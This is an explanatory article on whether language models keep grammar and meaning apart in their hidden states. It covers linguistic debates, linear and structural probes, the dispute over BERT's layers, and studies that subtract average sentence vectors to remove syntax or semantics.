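# Separating Grammar from Meaning Inside Language Model Layers

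## What it means to separate grammar from meaning inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it converts the text into long lists of numbers that carry information about both a sentence's structure (syntax) and its meaning (semantics). A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are* rather than *is* must encode something about the grammatical number of *keys*. If it then continues with *on the table* rather than *in the soup*, it must also encode something about what keys are.

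Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried for about a decade to find out how far a model separates grammar from meaning. The answer also matters outside linguistics, because other researchers look inside models for signs of truthfulness or deception. A detector that responded to the wording of lies instead of the lying itself would fail when the wording changed.

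### Hidden states, layers and directions

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In large models the list has thousands of entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. For example, in *the keys to the cabinet*, they can carry the information that *keys* is plural to the vector at *cabinet*, where the model must predict *is* or *are*. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

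Both parts add their results to the vector that came in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for one layer as:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Each layer adds to this vector, so the hidden state after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything the heads and MLPs in the first 20 layers have added.

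Each entry in a hidden state is a neuron, or unit, and the obvious plan is to look for the grammar neurons. This often disappoints. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, and Barez and colleagues point to a deeper reason not to expect much of them. No operation in the running sum acts on the entries one at a time, so nothing makes the axis of a single neuron more meaningful than a slanted line that cuts across hundreds of them. (Neurons inside an MLP have a better claim, because a nonlinear function does act on each of those separately.)

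Researchers mostly look for directions, which are lines through the space of hidden states. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations, like a plane in ordinary space. To read a hidden state along a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts have a direction along which this reading measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding that direction to the hidden state pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. Much of the work on grammar and meaning still relies on it, although a method that subtracts directions will miss anything a model stores in a nonlinear form.

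### The dispute over where grammar stops

Syntax covers word classes, word order, agreement and the relations between phrases. Semantics covers what a good paraphrase or translation preserves. Linguists have argued for almost seventy years about how sharply the two can be separated.

Noam Chomsky argued for a sharp separation between grammar and meaning in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), using the famous sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." It makes no sense, yet English speakers accept its form and reject the same words in reverse order. In *The Autonomy of Syntax*, Adger (2017) adds one letter to the example. "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously" is no less meaningful than the original, but it is ungrammatical. A sentence can also be understandable but ungrammatical, like "The child seems sleeping." Even sentences with similar meanings can follow different grammatical rules.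 "Anson likes Lilly" and "Anson is fond of Lilly" mean nearly the same, but only the first can be made passive.

Chomsky's thesis is narrower than it is often taken to be. As Adger reads it, the thesis is that grammar can't be reduced to meaning or probability, not that it is unconnected to them. On this view, much of meaning depends on syntactic structure. Adger also separates the claim that the rules for building sentences work on form alone from the claim that the categories those rules use, such as numeral or adjective, belong to syntax alone. The claim about categories is less firm. For instance, Adger suggests that English has "those three green balls" and not "those green three balls" because picking out the green ones before counting takes less mental work.

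Many functionalist linguists, who explain grammar by what speakers use it for, accept that some of its rules are arbitrary but deny that syntax is self-contained. Construction-based linguists go further and treat sentence patterns as meaningful in themselves. Goldberg, in *Constructions* (2003), uses a line from a children's book, "He sneezed his tooth right across town." *Sneeze* does not normally mean moving an object, so the idea that he caused the tooth to move comes from the pattern of subject, verb, object and path. Such patterns belong to argument structure, the part of grammar that determines who does what to whom. On Goldberg's view, removing the pattern would also remove some of the meaning.

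Adger's reply relies on binding, the dependence of a pronoun on an earlier phrase. In "No woman denies that she has written a novel", *she* can stand for each woman in turn. In "A man who no woman likes denies that she has written a novel", *she* has to be somebody else, because *no woman* is inside a relative clause and cannot bind a pronoun outside it. On one rival account, a phrase can bind a pronoun when it refers to the more prominent thing in the scene. Adger answers with "Each book contains its author's biography", where *each book* binds *its* although the book, as the container, is only the background to the biography. This is good evidence that structure explains something about binding that prominence alone cannot. It is also a case where structure determines what a sentence can mean.

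Negation is hard to fit into a division that assigns words to meaning and their arrangement to grammar. "The guard who was not asleep answered" and "The guard who was asleep did not answer" both contain *not*, but what it negates depends on the clause it belongs to. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that older methods of deriving words' meanings from the words that appear around them handled ordinary vocabulary very well but had trouble with function words and logical entailment. To handle negation, a language model has to combine the word with its place in the sentence at some point in its processing.

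Language models have not settled the dispute. In 2017 Adger cited neural networks that failed at long-distance agreement unless researchers trained them on it explicitly. Later research has weakened that part of the argument. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, point to probing and intervention studies in which models do represent hierarchical structure. They hold that today's models are compatible with Chomsky's tradition and are also a success for the usage-based one. Neither school predicts any particular arrangement of vectors. But both accept that form and meaning constrain each other in places, so some overlap between the two in a model's hidden states may reflect how English works rather than a flaw in the model.

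### Holding one fixed while the other varies

To isolate grammar, an experimenter needs sentences that share their grammar and as little else as possible. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) pairs "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" with "A clever fox hid behind a bush." Both sentences have the same part-of-speech template (determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun), which stands in for syntax. If the hidden states of such pairs are more similar than those of random pairs, shared content cannot be the reason.

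For meaning, they do the reverse and group sentences that share a meaning but differ in form. They group "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and with translations such as the Spanish "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas."

Both stand-ins are imperfect. A template records the classes of words but not how the words group together. In an example from Acevedo and colleagues, "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same template as "I liked the twist in the plot," even though "with a spoon" modifies "ate" and "in the plot" modifies "twist." They checked samples by hand and found that each template tended to have a single structure, so the problem is probably small in their data. Templates are also too strict, which the check does not address. "The fox hid" and "The clever fox hid" have different templates, and these are treated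 as no more alike than any other two. Sentences with the same template also often share small words such as *we* and *the*, so a little of their resemblance may come from vocabulary.

Paraphrases lose shades of meaning that depend on form. Goldberg contrasts "Liza bought a book for Zach" with "Liza bought Zach a book." Only the first can mean that Liza bought the book because Zach was too busy to go to the shop; the second requires that she meant Zach to have it. A dataset that treats the two sentences as equivalent ignores this difference. Paraphrases also tend to share words, so a model's representations of them can be similar for a reason that has little to do with meaning. Translation removes most of the shared vocabulary, but a faithful Spanish translation keeps much of the English word order. Adding languages such as Turkish, which puts the verb last, reduces this overlap in word order.

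### Readable, separately placed, separately used

Suppose an experiment of this kind comes out well. It may support any of three conclusions, and writers often slide from one to another.

The weakest sense of separation is that researchers can read the information from the model's hidden states. To test this, they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as word class from those states. High accuracy shows that the information is there, provided the probe has not just memorised each word's label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a control task that gives each word a random label, which a probe can predict well only by memorising.

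A model might represent grammar and meaning in different neurons or in different directions across the same neurons, or the two representations might overlap. Probes for both can score highly in any of these cases, so high scores alone don't show whether grammar and meaning are separate.

Testing whether a model uses grammar and meaning separately requires changing its hidden state and seeing what happens to the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found that the states from which probes could read the count were not always the ones that affected the answer. It used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one input into its run on another. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the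 final layer, probes could read the count at those positions, but replacing the states there no longer affected the answer. Because these were vision models, the result shows only that such gaps can occur. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly found that many of the features probes relied on to predict a model's behaviour did not appear to drive that behaviour, though a smaller set influenced both the predictions and the behaviour.

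Separate places do not guarantee separate use either. Grammar and meaning could lie in perfectly distinct subspaces that every later layer reads together.

The strictest test of separate use comes from the study of brain damage. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) summarises the textbook picture, in which people with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and broken grammar but still understand, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. This pattern is a double dissociation, meaning that removing either of two components impairs only that component's own task. If we saw only damage that ruins grammar and spares comprehension, grammar might simply be the more fragile skill, which any damage would impair first. Also finding damage that impairs meaning but spares grammar rules out that explanation.

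Even in people, the evidence on language is mixed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard, but note that extensive brain imaging has found no reliable split between syntax and semantics at the level of voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can resolve. In a language model, a full double dissociation would mean that removing the grammar subspace makes the model write "The keys to the cabinet is" while it can still say where the keys are, and that removing the meaning subspace makes it lose track of the keys while its subject-verb agreement stays flawless. Saha and colleagues ran ablations of this sort, removing components and measuring task performance, on smaller recurrent networks. For language models, they measured which sentences lay close together in each subspace, not what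 the models wrote.

### A model with two neurons

The geometry is easier to see in a toy model whose hidden states have only two entries. Let *g* be the grammar direction and *m* the meaning direction, both vectors of length 1, and write *h* · *m* for the reading of a hidden state *h* along *m*. Removing grammar means subtracting whatever part of *h* lies along *g*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *g*) *g*

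If the grammar direction *g* = (1, 0) and the meaning direction *m* = (0, 1) are perpendicular, a sentence with three units of grammar and one of meaning has the hidden state (3, 1). Removing grammar leaves (0, 1) and removing meaning leaves (3, 0), so removing either one doesn't change the amount of the other.

If *m* instead meets *g* at 60 degrees, *m* is roughly (0.5, 0.87) and *g* · *m* is 0.5. A hidden state that consists of one unit of meaning and nothing else, so that *h* = *m*, has a reading of 1 along meaning and 0.5 along grammar, even though it contains no grammar. Removing grammar therefore subtracts half of *g*, which lowers the reading along meaning to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. For any angle θ between *m* and *g*, the share of the meaning reading that remains is 1 − cos²θ, which is 0.97 at 80 degrees and 0.5 at 45.

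After the removal, the hidden state is (0, 0.87). Its length still varies exactly with the amount of meaning, so a new probe trained on the remaining vectors would recover the meaning in full. But a later layer of the model keeps its old weights, and if it reads along *m* it gets 0.75. The same removal can thus leave the information fully readable and still disturb the model's use of it.

Finally, if we rotate both directions in the earlier perpendicular pair by 45 degrees, *g* becomes about (0.71, 0.71) and *m* about (−0.71, 0.71). The sentence with three units of grammar and one of meaning becomes about (1.41, 2.83), and each neuron carries a mixture of the two. Switching off the first neuron changes grammar from 3 to 2 and meaning from 1 to 2, so the two readings can no longer be told apart. Removing the direction *g* instead reduces grammar to 0 and leaves meaning unchanged at 1.

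Saha and colleagues make the same point about networks of realistic size, where a rotation can spread two independent functions over every neuron and still keep their subspaces distinct. A search for a grammar neuron in the rotated toy model would find nothing, even though the grammar direction is as separate from meaning as it was before the rotation. Rotation preserves angles, so it cannot make the 60-degree pair perpendicular. That requires a map that also stretches the space.

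## What probes find at each layer

The simplest way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a classifier, called a probe, on it. Suppose a researcher wants to know where a model represents whether a noun is singular or plural. They run a few thousand sentences through the model and save the hidden state at every noun after every layer. The labels, +1 for plural and −1 for singular, come from an annotated corpus. They then train a probe on the vectors from one layer, test it on sentences not used for training, and repeat this for every layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The results form a curve showing how accurately a probe can read the property at each depth.

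A linear probe learns a weight vector *w*, with one number for each entry of the hidden state, and an offset *b*. It predicts "plural" when the score *w* · *h* + *b* is above zero. This is a reading along a direction, as in the toy model, except that training chooses the direction. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, fit their probes by finding the *w* and *b* that minimise

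Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*y*ᵢ(*w* · *h*ᵢ + *b*))) + λ‖*w*‖²

where *h*ᵢ is the hidden state of example *i* and *y*ᵢ is its label. A noun with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum if it really is plural, but 3.05 if it is singular. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set. Researchers build probes for truth and deception in much the same way, with different labels.

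In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on models from BERT to Llama 3.1, in six languages. One probe predicted the dictionary word behind each form (*walk* for *walked*), and another predicted the inflection (past tense). Accuracy on the dictionary word started at 80 to 100% in the first layers and fell with depth, in Turkish from 95% to 25%. Accuracy on inflection stayed above 90% at every layer in most of the languages. Accuracy on the dictionary word fell less when the probe was a small neural network, so the later layers seem to keep some information about the word in a form that a linear probe can't read.

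### Checking for memorisation

More powerful probes also have a drawback, because they can memorise more. To measure how much, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. These give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so every *cabinet* might be a 7 and every *spoon* a 2. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A score of 97% on grammatical number would reveal very little about the model if the probe also scored 95% on the control, but it would be much more convincing if the control score were 60%.

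A control task does not detect a probe that has learned only a real but superficial regularity, such as the final *-s* of most English plurals, so such a probe can still have a high selectivity score. To detect it, researchers need test items in which the surface cue points to the wrong answer.

### A probe for whole trees

Number and tense are labels on individual words, but much of syntax consists of relations between words. Linguists often draw these relations as a dependency tree, in which each word links to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", *chef* links directly to *was*, even though *store* is the word right before *was*. The path from *store* to *was* has four links and runs through *to*, *went* and *chef*.

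Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states encode these distances. Their structural probe is a matrix *B*, a map that can rotate the space, stretch it and discard directions. They looked for a *B* under which the squared distance between two words' vectors comes close to *d*ᵢⱼ, the number of links between the words:

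*d*ᵢⱼ ≈ ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

Training chooses the *B* that minimises the total mismatch over all pairs of words in all sentences,

Σ_S (1/|*S*|²) Σᵢⱼ | *d*ᵢⱼ − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

where |*S*| is the number of words in sentence *S*. To turn the distances back into a tree, the researcher joins up all the words with the smallest possible total distance and counts how many of the resulting links match the linguists' tree.

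Hewitt explains in his blog post on the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that he squares the distance because it works considerably better in practice. Squared distances can also match the number of links between words in the tree exactly. Suppose every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links. If *chef* sits at the origin, *was* is one step away, and *store* is three steps away in three other directions. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between *was* and *store* is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the number of links between them. Ordinary distances cannot reproduce the tree. *The*, *went* and *was* are each one link from *chef* and two links from each other, so every pair of them would have to lie on opposite sides of *chef*, which is impossible for three points.

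Hewitt and Manning found suitable maps for BERT and for ELMo, an older network, but not for simpler baselines. In the blog post's examples, the map kept a singular subject close to its verb even with several plural nouns in between. It did so even when the verb was wrongly plural, so the map was probably not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. These were only a handful of sentences, and the trees also contained mistakes that no parser would make, such as linking *the* to a verb.

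### The dispute over BERT's layers

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) suggested that grammar and meaning might appear in a neat order across the layers of BERT, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. Tenney, Das and Pavlick probed BERT on eight tasks, ranging from word classes to semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). Older language software handled such tasks one after another, in a pipeline.

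For each task, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. Each probe could use one more layer than the one before, so they could measure how much accuracy each layer added. They averaged the layer numbers, weighted by these gains, to get the task's "expected layer". Word classes had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled *Toronto* a city, and switched to an organisation (the team) only after they had identified it as the thing smoked. Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory, but the idea that BERT does syntax first and semantics later became widely accepted.

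Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) argued in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* that the evidence was inconclusive. The gains for the tasks closest to meaning were spread across almost all of the layers, which makes an average misleading. If a task gained the same amount at each of BERT-large's 24 layers, its expected layer would be 12.5, even though nothing special happened there. A task with most of its gains near the bottom would get a lower number. The apparent order may therefore reflect how widely a task's information is spread rather than where it is. Every task made its largest gain within the first four layers, and six of the eight made it in the first layer.

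Niu and colleagues also tested a similar claim by Jawahar and colleagues, who in 2019 placed surface information such as sentence length in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They compared each task's best layer with this order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and close to 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.596 for all ten tasks, but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. With their own new probe, trained from 20 random starting points, the figures were 0.503 and 0.134. BERT does seem to hold surface information in its lower layers, but the order of syntax and semantics is much less clear.

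This test has a weakness too, because its "semantic" tasks included tense and the number of the subject, which Niu and colleagues agree are arguably grammar. If grammatical tasks are on both sides of the comparison, a weak correlation is not very surprising. The result undermines the evidence for the 2019 order, but it doesn't show that grammar and meaning occupy the same layers.

The layer where linguistic knowledge appears also seems to depend on the word, so a single number for "the syntax layer" averages over these differences. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) looked at which words BERT would predict from each layer instead of using a probe. They confirmed that different kinds of knowledge appear at different depths, but found that the depths differed between word classes. Niu and colleagues found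 something similar when they probed for the depth of a sentence's syntax tree. Their probe relied on prepositions mostly around layer 3 of 12 and on nouns around layer 7.

### Syntax in the middle layers

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on what transformers learn about syntax. Of these, 56 reported which layers probes for syntax did best in, most often the middle ones. Most of these studies describe syntax as stronger there, not absent elsewhere. They don't agree on where the middle ends. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered syntactic information. That figure may be somewhat too high, because researchers are more likely to publish a probe that works. The literature is also narrow, since 69% of the articles cover only English, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results.

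The middle layers hold more than grammar. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) studied phrases like "day to day", in which a noun repeats around *to*. Probes distinguished real instances of this pattern from look-alikes, and did best in the later middle layers. Construction-based linguists such as Goldberg regard the pattern as a pairing of form and meaning.

The review found a mismatch between probing results and model behaviour. A common test of behaviour uses minimal pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and counts how often the model gives the grammatical version a higher probability. Chance is 50%. On BLiMP, a large English collection of such pairs, the median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement, but below 75% on binding, argument structure and quantifiers, which involve both syntax and semantics.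 Probing studies reported success about equally often for both kinds of phenomena.

Graichen and colleagues had to code each study as a success, a failure or mixed, so probes with 80% and 95% accuracy could both count as successes. This may partly explain the mismatch, which they take as further evidence that a successful probe is not a reliable measure of how well a model uses syntax.

### Do better probe scores mean better grammar?

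Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and two other syntax probes on each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. They then compared the probes' accuracy on the grammatical sentences in BLiMP with the share of minimal pairs that each model got right.

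Models' probe scores had almost no relationship to their accuracy on BLiMP's sentence pairs, though the two should have risen together if the probes measured grammatical knowledge. Differences in the structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy, and the link was not statistically significant. A probe that had to identify the word each word depends on predicted accuracy no better. None of the three probes predicted the models' performance even on subject-verb agreement, which depends on finding the right subject.

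The one exception was agreement between a pronoun like *themselves* and the phrase it refers to. Two of the syntax probes predicted performance there, but this may be a coincidence. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a probe on something other than syntax, the distances between words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. That probe predicted how well models handled irregular word forms, although it had no obvious connection to them. With 13 phenomena and several probes, a few coincidences are likely.

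They also looked at single links, such as the one between subject and verb that a model should need to choose between *is* and *are*. On three of the four difficult sets of pairs they examined, whether the probe found the crucial link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40 to 60% of the time for most models, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

These results mean that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how grammatical a model's output will be. They do not show that models ignore syntax, because a sample of 32 models could miss a weak relationship, and models may encode structure in a form that differs from the trees linguists draw.

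### When the wording misleads

Choo and colleagues probed for something closer to meaning, which was what a user's request would require of an AI system. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right on 94.02% of 920 test requests.

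Choo and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and pairs of adjacent words and has no access to the model. It reached 83.26%. Most of the probe's success on this test could have come from vocabulary alone, so it isn't strong evidence that the model represents what is being asked.

They therefore wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user mentions that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many cables the report lists. The title suggests that the model needs to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The table gives the share of requests with all three labels correct.

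| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Separate sentence-embedding model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

On the misleading requests, the probe's lead over the bag-of-words baseline doubled from about 11 percentage points to 22, so it must be using more than which words occur. Its own accuracy fell by a third, so it also relies on word occurrence. The ordinary test could not have shown either result clearly. Some of the fall may have other causes, since language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, which were new rather than reworded versions of the ordinary ones. The accuracy of probes on three other models fell to a similar level, between 58% and 62%.

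When the wording was misleading, the probe was still right 97% of the time about whether a request changes something, compared with 73% for outside information and 67% for calculation. The first result is less impressive than it looks because the study bases that label on the literal verb, so the wording is the right evidence for it. For example, "find a hotel" never counts as a booking, whatever the user plans to do next.

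The best layers for the three labels were 14, 7 and 16 out of 32, but this is weak evidence about the order of processing. Layer 14 beat layer 22 by only one request out of the 160 used to choose between them, and in another model, Qwen 3 8B, the best layer for the same label was the last. The directions of the three probes were almost perpendicular to each other, but two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions nearly always are, and Choo and colleagues do not treat the angles as proof that the model keeps the three properties apart.

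When Choo and colleagues prompted Llama itself to label the same 920 ordinary requests, with four worked examples, it got all three labels right only 68% of the time. The probe had an advantage because it learned from 1,600 labelled examples. Still, this is another case where a probe can read information from the hidden states that the model's output does not reliably reflect. They did not test whether the model uses this information when it chooses a tool.

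## Removing grammar or meaning by subtracting average sentence vectors

Averaging hidden states is a simpler way to find a direction for grammar than training a probe, which requires labelled examples. If many sentences share their grammar and little else, the mean of their hidden states should keep that grammar, while the rest roughly cancels out. Researchers can then subtract this mean from a sentence's vector and see what information it loses.

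Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021), in *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, applied this idea to GPT-2, an early language model. They treated the hidden state of a sentence *w* as a sum of two parts:

*h*(*w*) = *s* + *z*(*w*)

Here *s* is common to all sentences with the same syntax, and *z*(*w*) is specific to this sentence. If the *z* parts average to zero, the mean over many such sentences approaches *s*. The leftover shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of sentences, so averaging ten sentences still leaves about a third of a typical *z*.

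For each sentence in a set of spoken stories, Caucheteux and colleagues generated ten others with the same structure and averaged their hidden states at layer 9 of 12. Linear models could predict word class from these averages, but not word frequency or the semantic category of a word. The researchers treated whatever the average did not contain as meaning. They then used the average and the remainder to predict the brain activity of 345 people who had listened to the stories, and found that syntax and semantics shared widely distributed brain areas.

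They acknowledge that defining meaning as whatever remains after subtracting grammar is crude, because style and emotional tone then count as meaning too. Acevedo and colleagues instead computed a separate average vector for meaning.

### One sentence, step by step

Acevedo and colleagues started with 2,098 English sentences in 96 part-of-speech templates, with at least five sentences per template. Language models wrote the sentences, and the researchers discarded templates that kept producing unnatural ones. They paired each sentence with a "syntax twin", which has the same template but an unrelated meaning. For example, the twin of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "We can barely see the stars."

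They ran all the sentences through DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and saved the hidden states after each layer. Every token has its own hidden state, so to get one vector per sentence, they either averaged the vectors of the last few tokens or concatenated them (joined them end to end). If each word is one token, the last three tokens of the example are *observe*, *the* and *rules*.

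The syntactic average *S* is the mean over all the twins with this template, such as "You could neatly arrange the items" and "She will kindly assist the newcomers." The semantic average *T* is the mean over translations of the sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Both averages exclude the original sentence, and *T* also excludes its English paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care."

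To remove grammar from the sentence's vector *X*, they use the subtraction from the two-neuron model, adjusted because *S* can have any length:

*X*′ = *X* − (*X* · *S* / |*S*|²) *S*

If the fraction in brackets is 0.4, for example, they subtract 0.4 *S*, and the new vector has no component along *S*. To remove meaning, they use *T* in place of *S*. Each template has its own grammar direction, and each sentence has its own meaning direction.

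Subtracting the whole average would be simpler, but it can create a resemblance between sentence vectors. In the early layers, the vector of an English sentence has almost nothing in common with that of its Spanish translation. When Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the whole translation vector from the vectors of both an English sentence and its paraphrase, the two became more similar because both now contained the negative of the translation vector.

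### Comparing neighbours

Their measure of similarity does not compare a sentence directly with its twin. Instead, it tests whether sentences that are close together have twins that are close together. Suppose that the original nearest to "We must carefully observe the rules" is another sentence from the dataset, "We will show off the new invention." The twins of these two are "We can barely see the stars" and "They must draw up a detailed plan." The researchers rank all the twins by their distance from the first twin and note the rank of the second. They do this for every original, and then repeat the procedure in the other direction, starting from the twins. The score is

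Similarity = 1 − (1/*N*²)(Σᵢ *r*ᵢ + Σᵢ *r*′ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of pairs, *r*ᵢ is the rank found among the twins and *r*′ᵢ is the rank found among the originals. If the nearest neighbours always match, every rank is 1 and the score is almost 1. If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is *N*/2 and the score is 0. With 2,000 pairs, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300. For semantic similarity, the paraphrase takes the place of the twin. As a check, Acevedo and colleagues paired the sentences at random, and the score was close to 0 at every layer.

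### Grammar throughout, meaning in the middle

Syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3 with concatenated tokens, and lower but still above 0.4 with averaged tokens. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not clearly drop until the last layer. It was higher with averaged tokens than with concatenated ones.

The reason is word order. Apart from a rescaling step, the squared distance between two concatenated vectors is the sum of the squared distances at each position. The endings "observe the rules" and "see the stars" match grammatically at every position: a verb, *the*, and a plural noun. The paraphrase ends in "followed with care", so concatenation compares *the* with *with*, and *rules* with *care*. Averaging ignores the order of the vectors, so it loses the position-by-position match between twins but avoids such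 mismatches between paraphrases.

In the first layers, the tokens have exchanged little information, so the high syntactic score there must come mostly from the classes of the individual words and from small words like *the* in matching positions. These cues are enough to tell templates apart, so the score is not evidence that the model has computed how the words group together.

Evidence from longer texts suggests that meaning is strongest in the central layers. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, used a one-directional version of the same measure on sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels. In DeepSeek-V3, the match between English and each of six other languages was best in the central layers. Using many tokens worked much better than using the last token alone, so information about meaning seems to be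 spread across the sentence.

The position of the peak depends on the model. Acevedo and colleagues found that semantic similarity peaked much earlier in the smaller Gemma3-12b than in DeepSeek-V3, then fell before recovering.

### What each removal changes

Removing a sentence's own syntactic average greatly lowered its syntactic similarity. Removing the semantic average greatly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the middle layers. Because subtracting any vector might lower similarity, Acevedo and colleagues also removed the averages of other templates or sentences, chosen at random. These usually had a smaller effect. With concatenated tokens, however, removing a random template's average also greatly lowered syntactic similarity in the middle layers, so it is unclear how much of the loss there is specific to the sentence's own template.

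Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this exception. It may arise because sentence vectors tend to share a large component. The average vector for the wrong template contains this component, so a sentence can have a large projection onto that average even when its grammar differs. Removing the projection then also subtracts some of the wrong template's grammar from the sentence's vector. Acevedo and colleagues describe subtracting the overall mean before their probe tests, which would prevent this, but do not mention doing so before their similarity tests.

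They then subtracted each average and measured the other kind of similarity. Subtracting the semantic average barely changed syntactic similarity, and subtracting a random semantic average had about the same small effect. Subtracting the syntactic average noticeably lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. This drop was larger than with a random syntactic average but smaller than with the semantic average. They conclude that the model encodes syntax roughly independently of meaning, while its encoding of meaning is only partly separable from syntax. They consider this compatible with the view that syntax is autonomous.

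The first half of this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. To test whether grammar survives the removal of meaning, they removed the semantic average of "We must carefully observe the rules" from both that sentence and its twin. But the twin is about seeing stars, so removing that average probably left nearly all of the twin's meaning in place.

### The probe results

Acevedo and colleagues also ran two tests that do not depend on neighbours. For syntax, they trained a linear probe on the twins to identify which of 96 templates a sentence follows, and tested it on the originals. For meaning, they compared each original with every paraphrase and counted how often the correct one was among the three most similar. For example, the correct paraphrase of "We must carefully observe the rules" is "The rules must be followed with care". The table gives the best result at any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

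| Component removed | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random semantic average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A random syntactic average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The separation looks clean because each removal damages its own task and leaves the other intact, while removing random averages does little to either. The results for Gemma3-12b and another small model, Qwen2-7b, had the same pattern, with template accuracy falling to 0.01 in both. These tests show only what a probe or a similarity search can read from the vectors. Showing that the models use grammar and meaning separately would require a double dissociation in their behaviour.

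The collapse in template accuracy also follows almost automatically from the method. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, a concept is safe from linear classifiers exactly when the vectors of every class have the same mean. After the overall mean has gone, the vectors of one template have a mean close to *S*. Removing the part along *S* turns that mean into

*S* − (*S* · *S* / |*S*|²) *S* = 0

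The same happens for all 96 templates, so their means end up close to zero and a linear probe has almost no information left for telling them apart. The probe in this experiment was trained on unaltered twins, which makes its task even harder.

The information may still be there, however. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that prevents every linear classifier from recovering a concept and, once fitted, can be applied to sentences without labels. The removal by Acevedo and colleagues does need a label, because they have to know a sentence's template to choose which average to remove. *Oracle LEACE*, a blog post from EleutherAI, the group behind the formula, warns that erasing with the true label can make a concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to recover. That could happen here because, after the removal, a sentence's component along its own template's average is exactly zero, but its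 components along the other 95 averages usually are not. A classifier that looked for the zero could identify the template almost every time.

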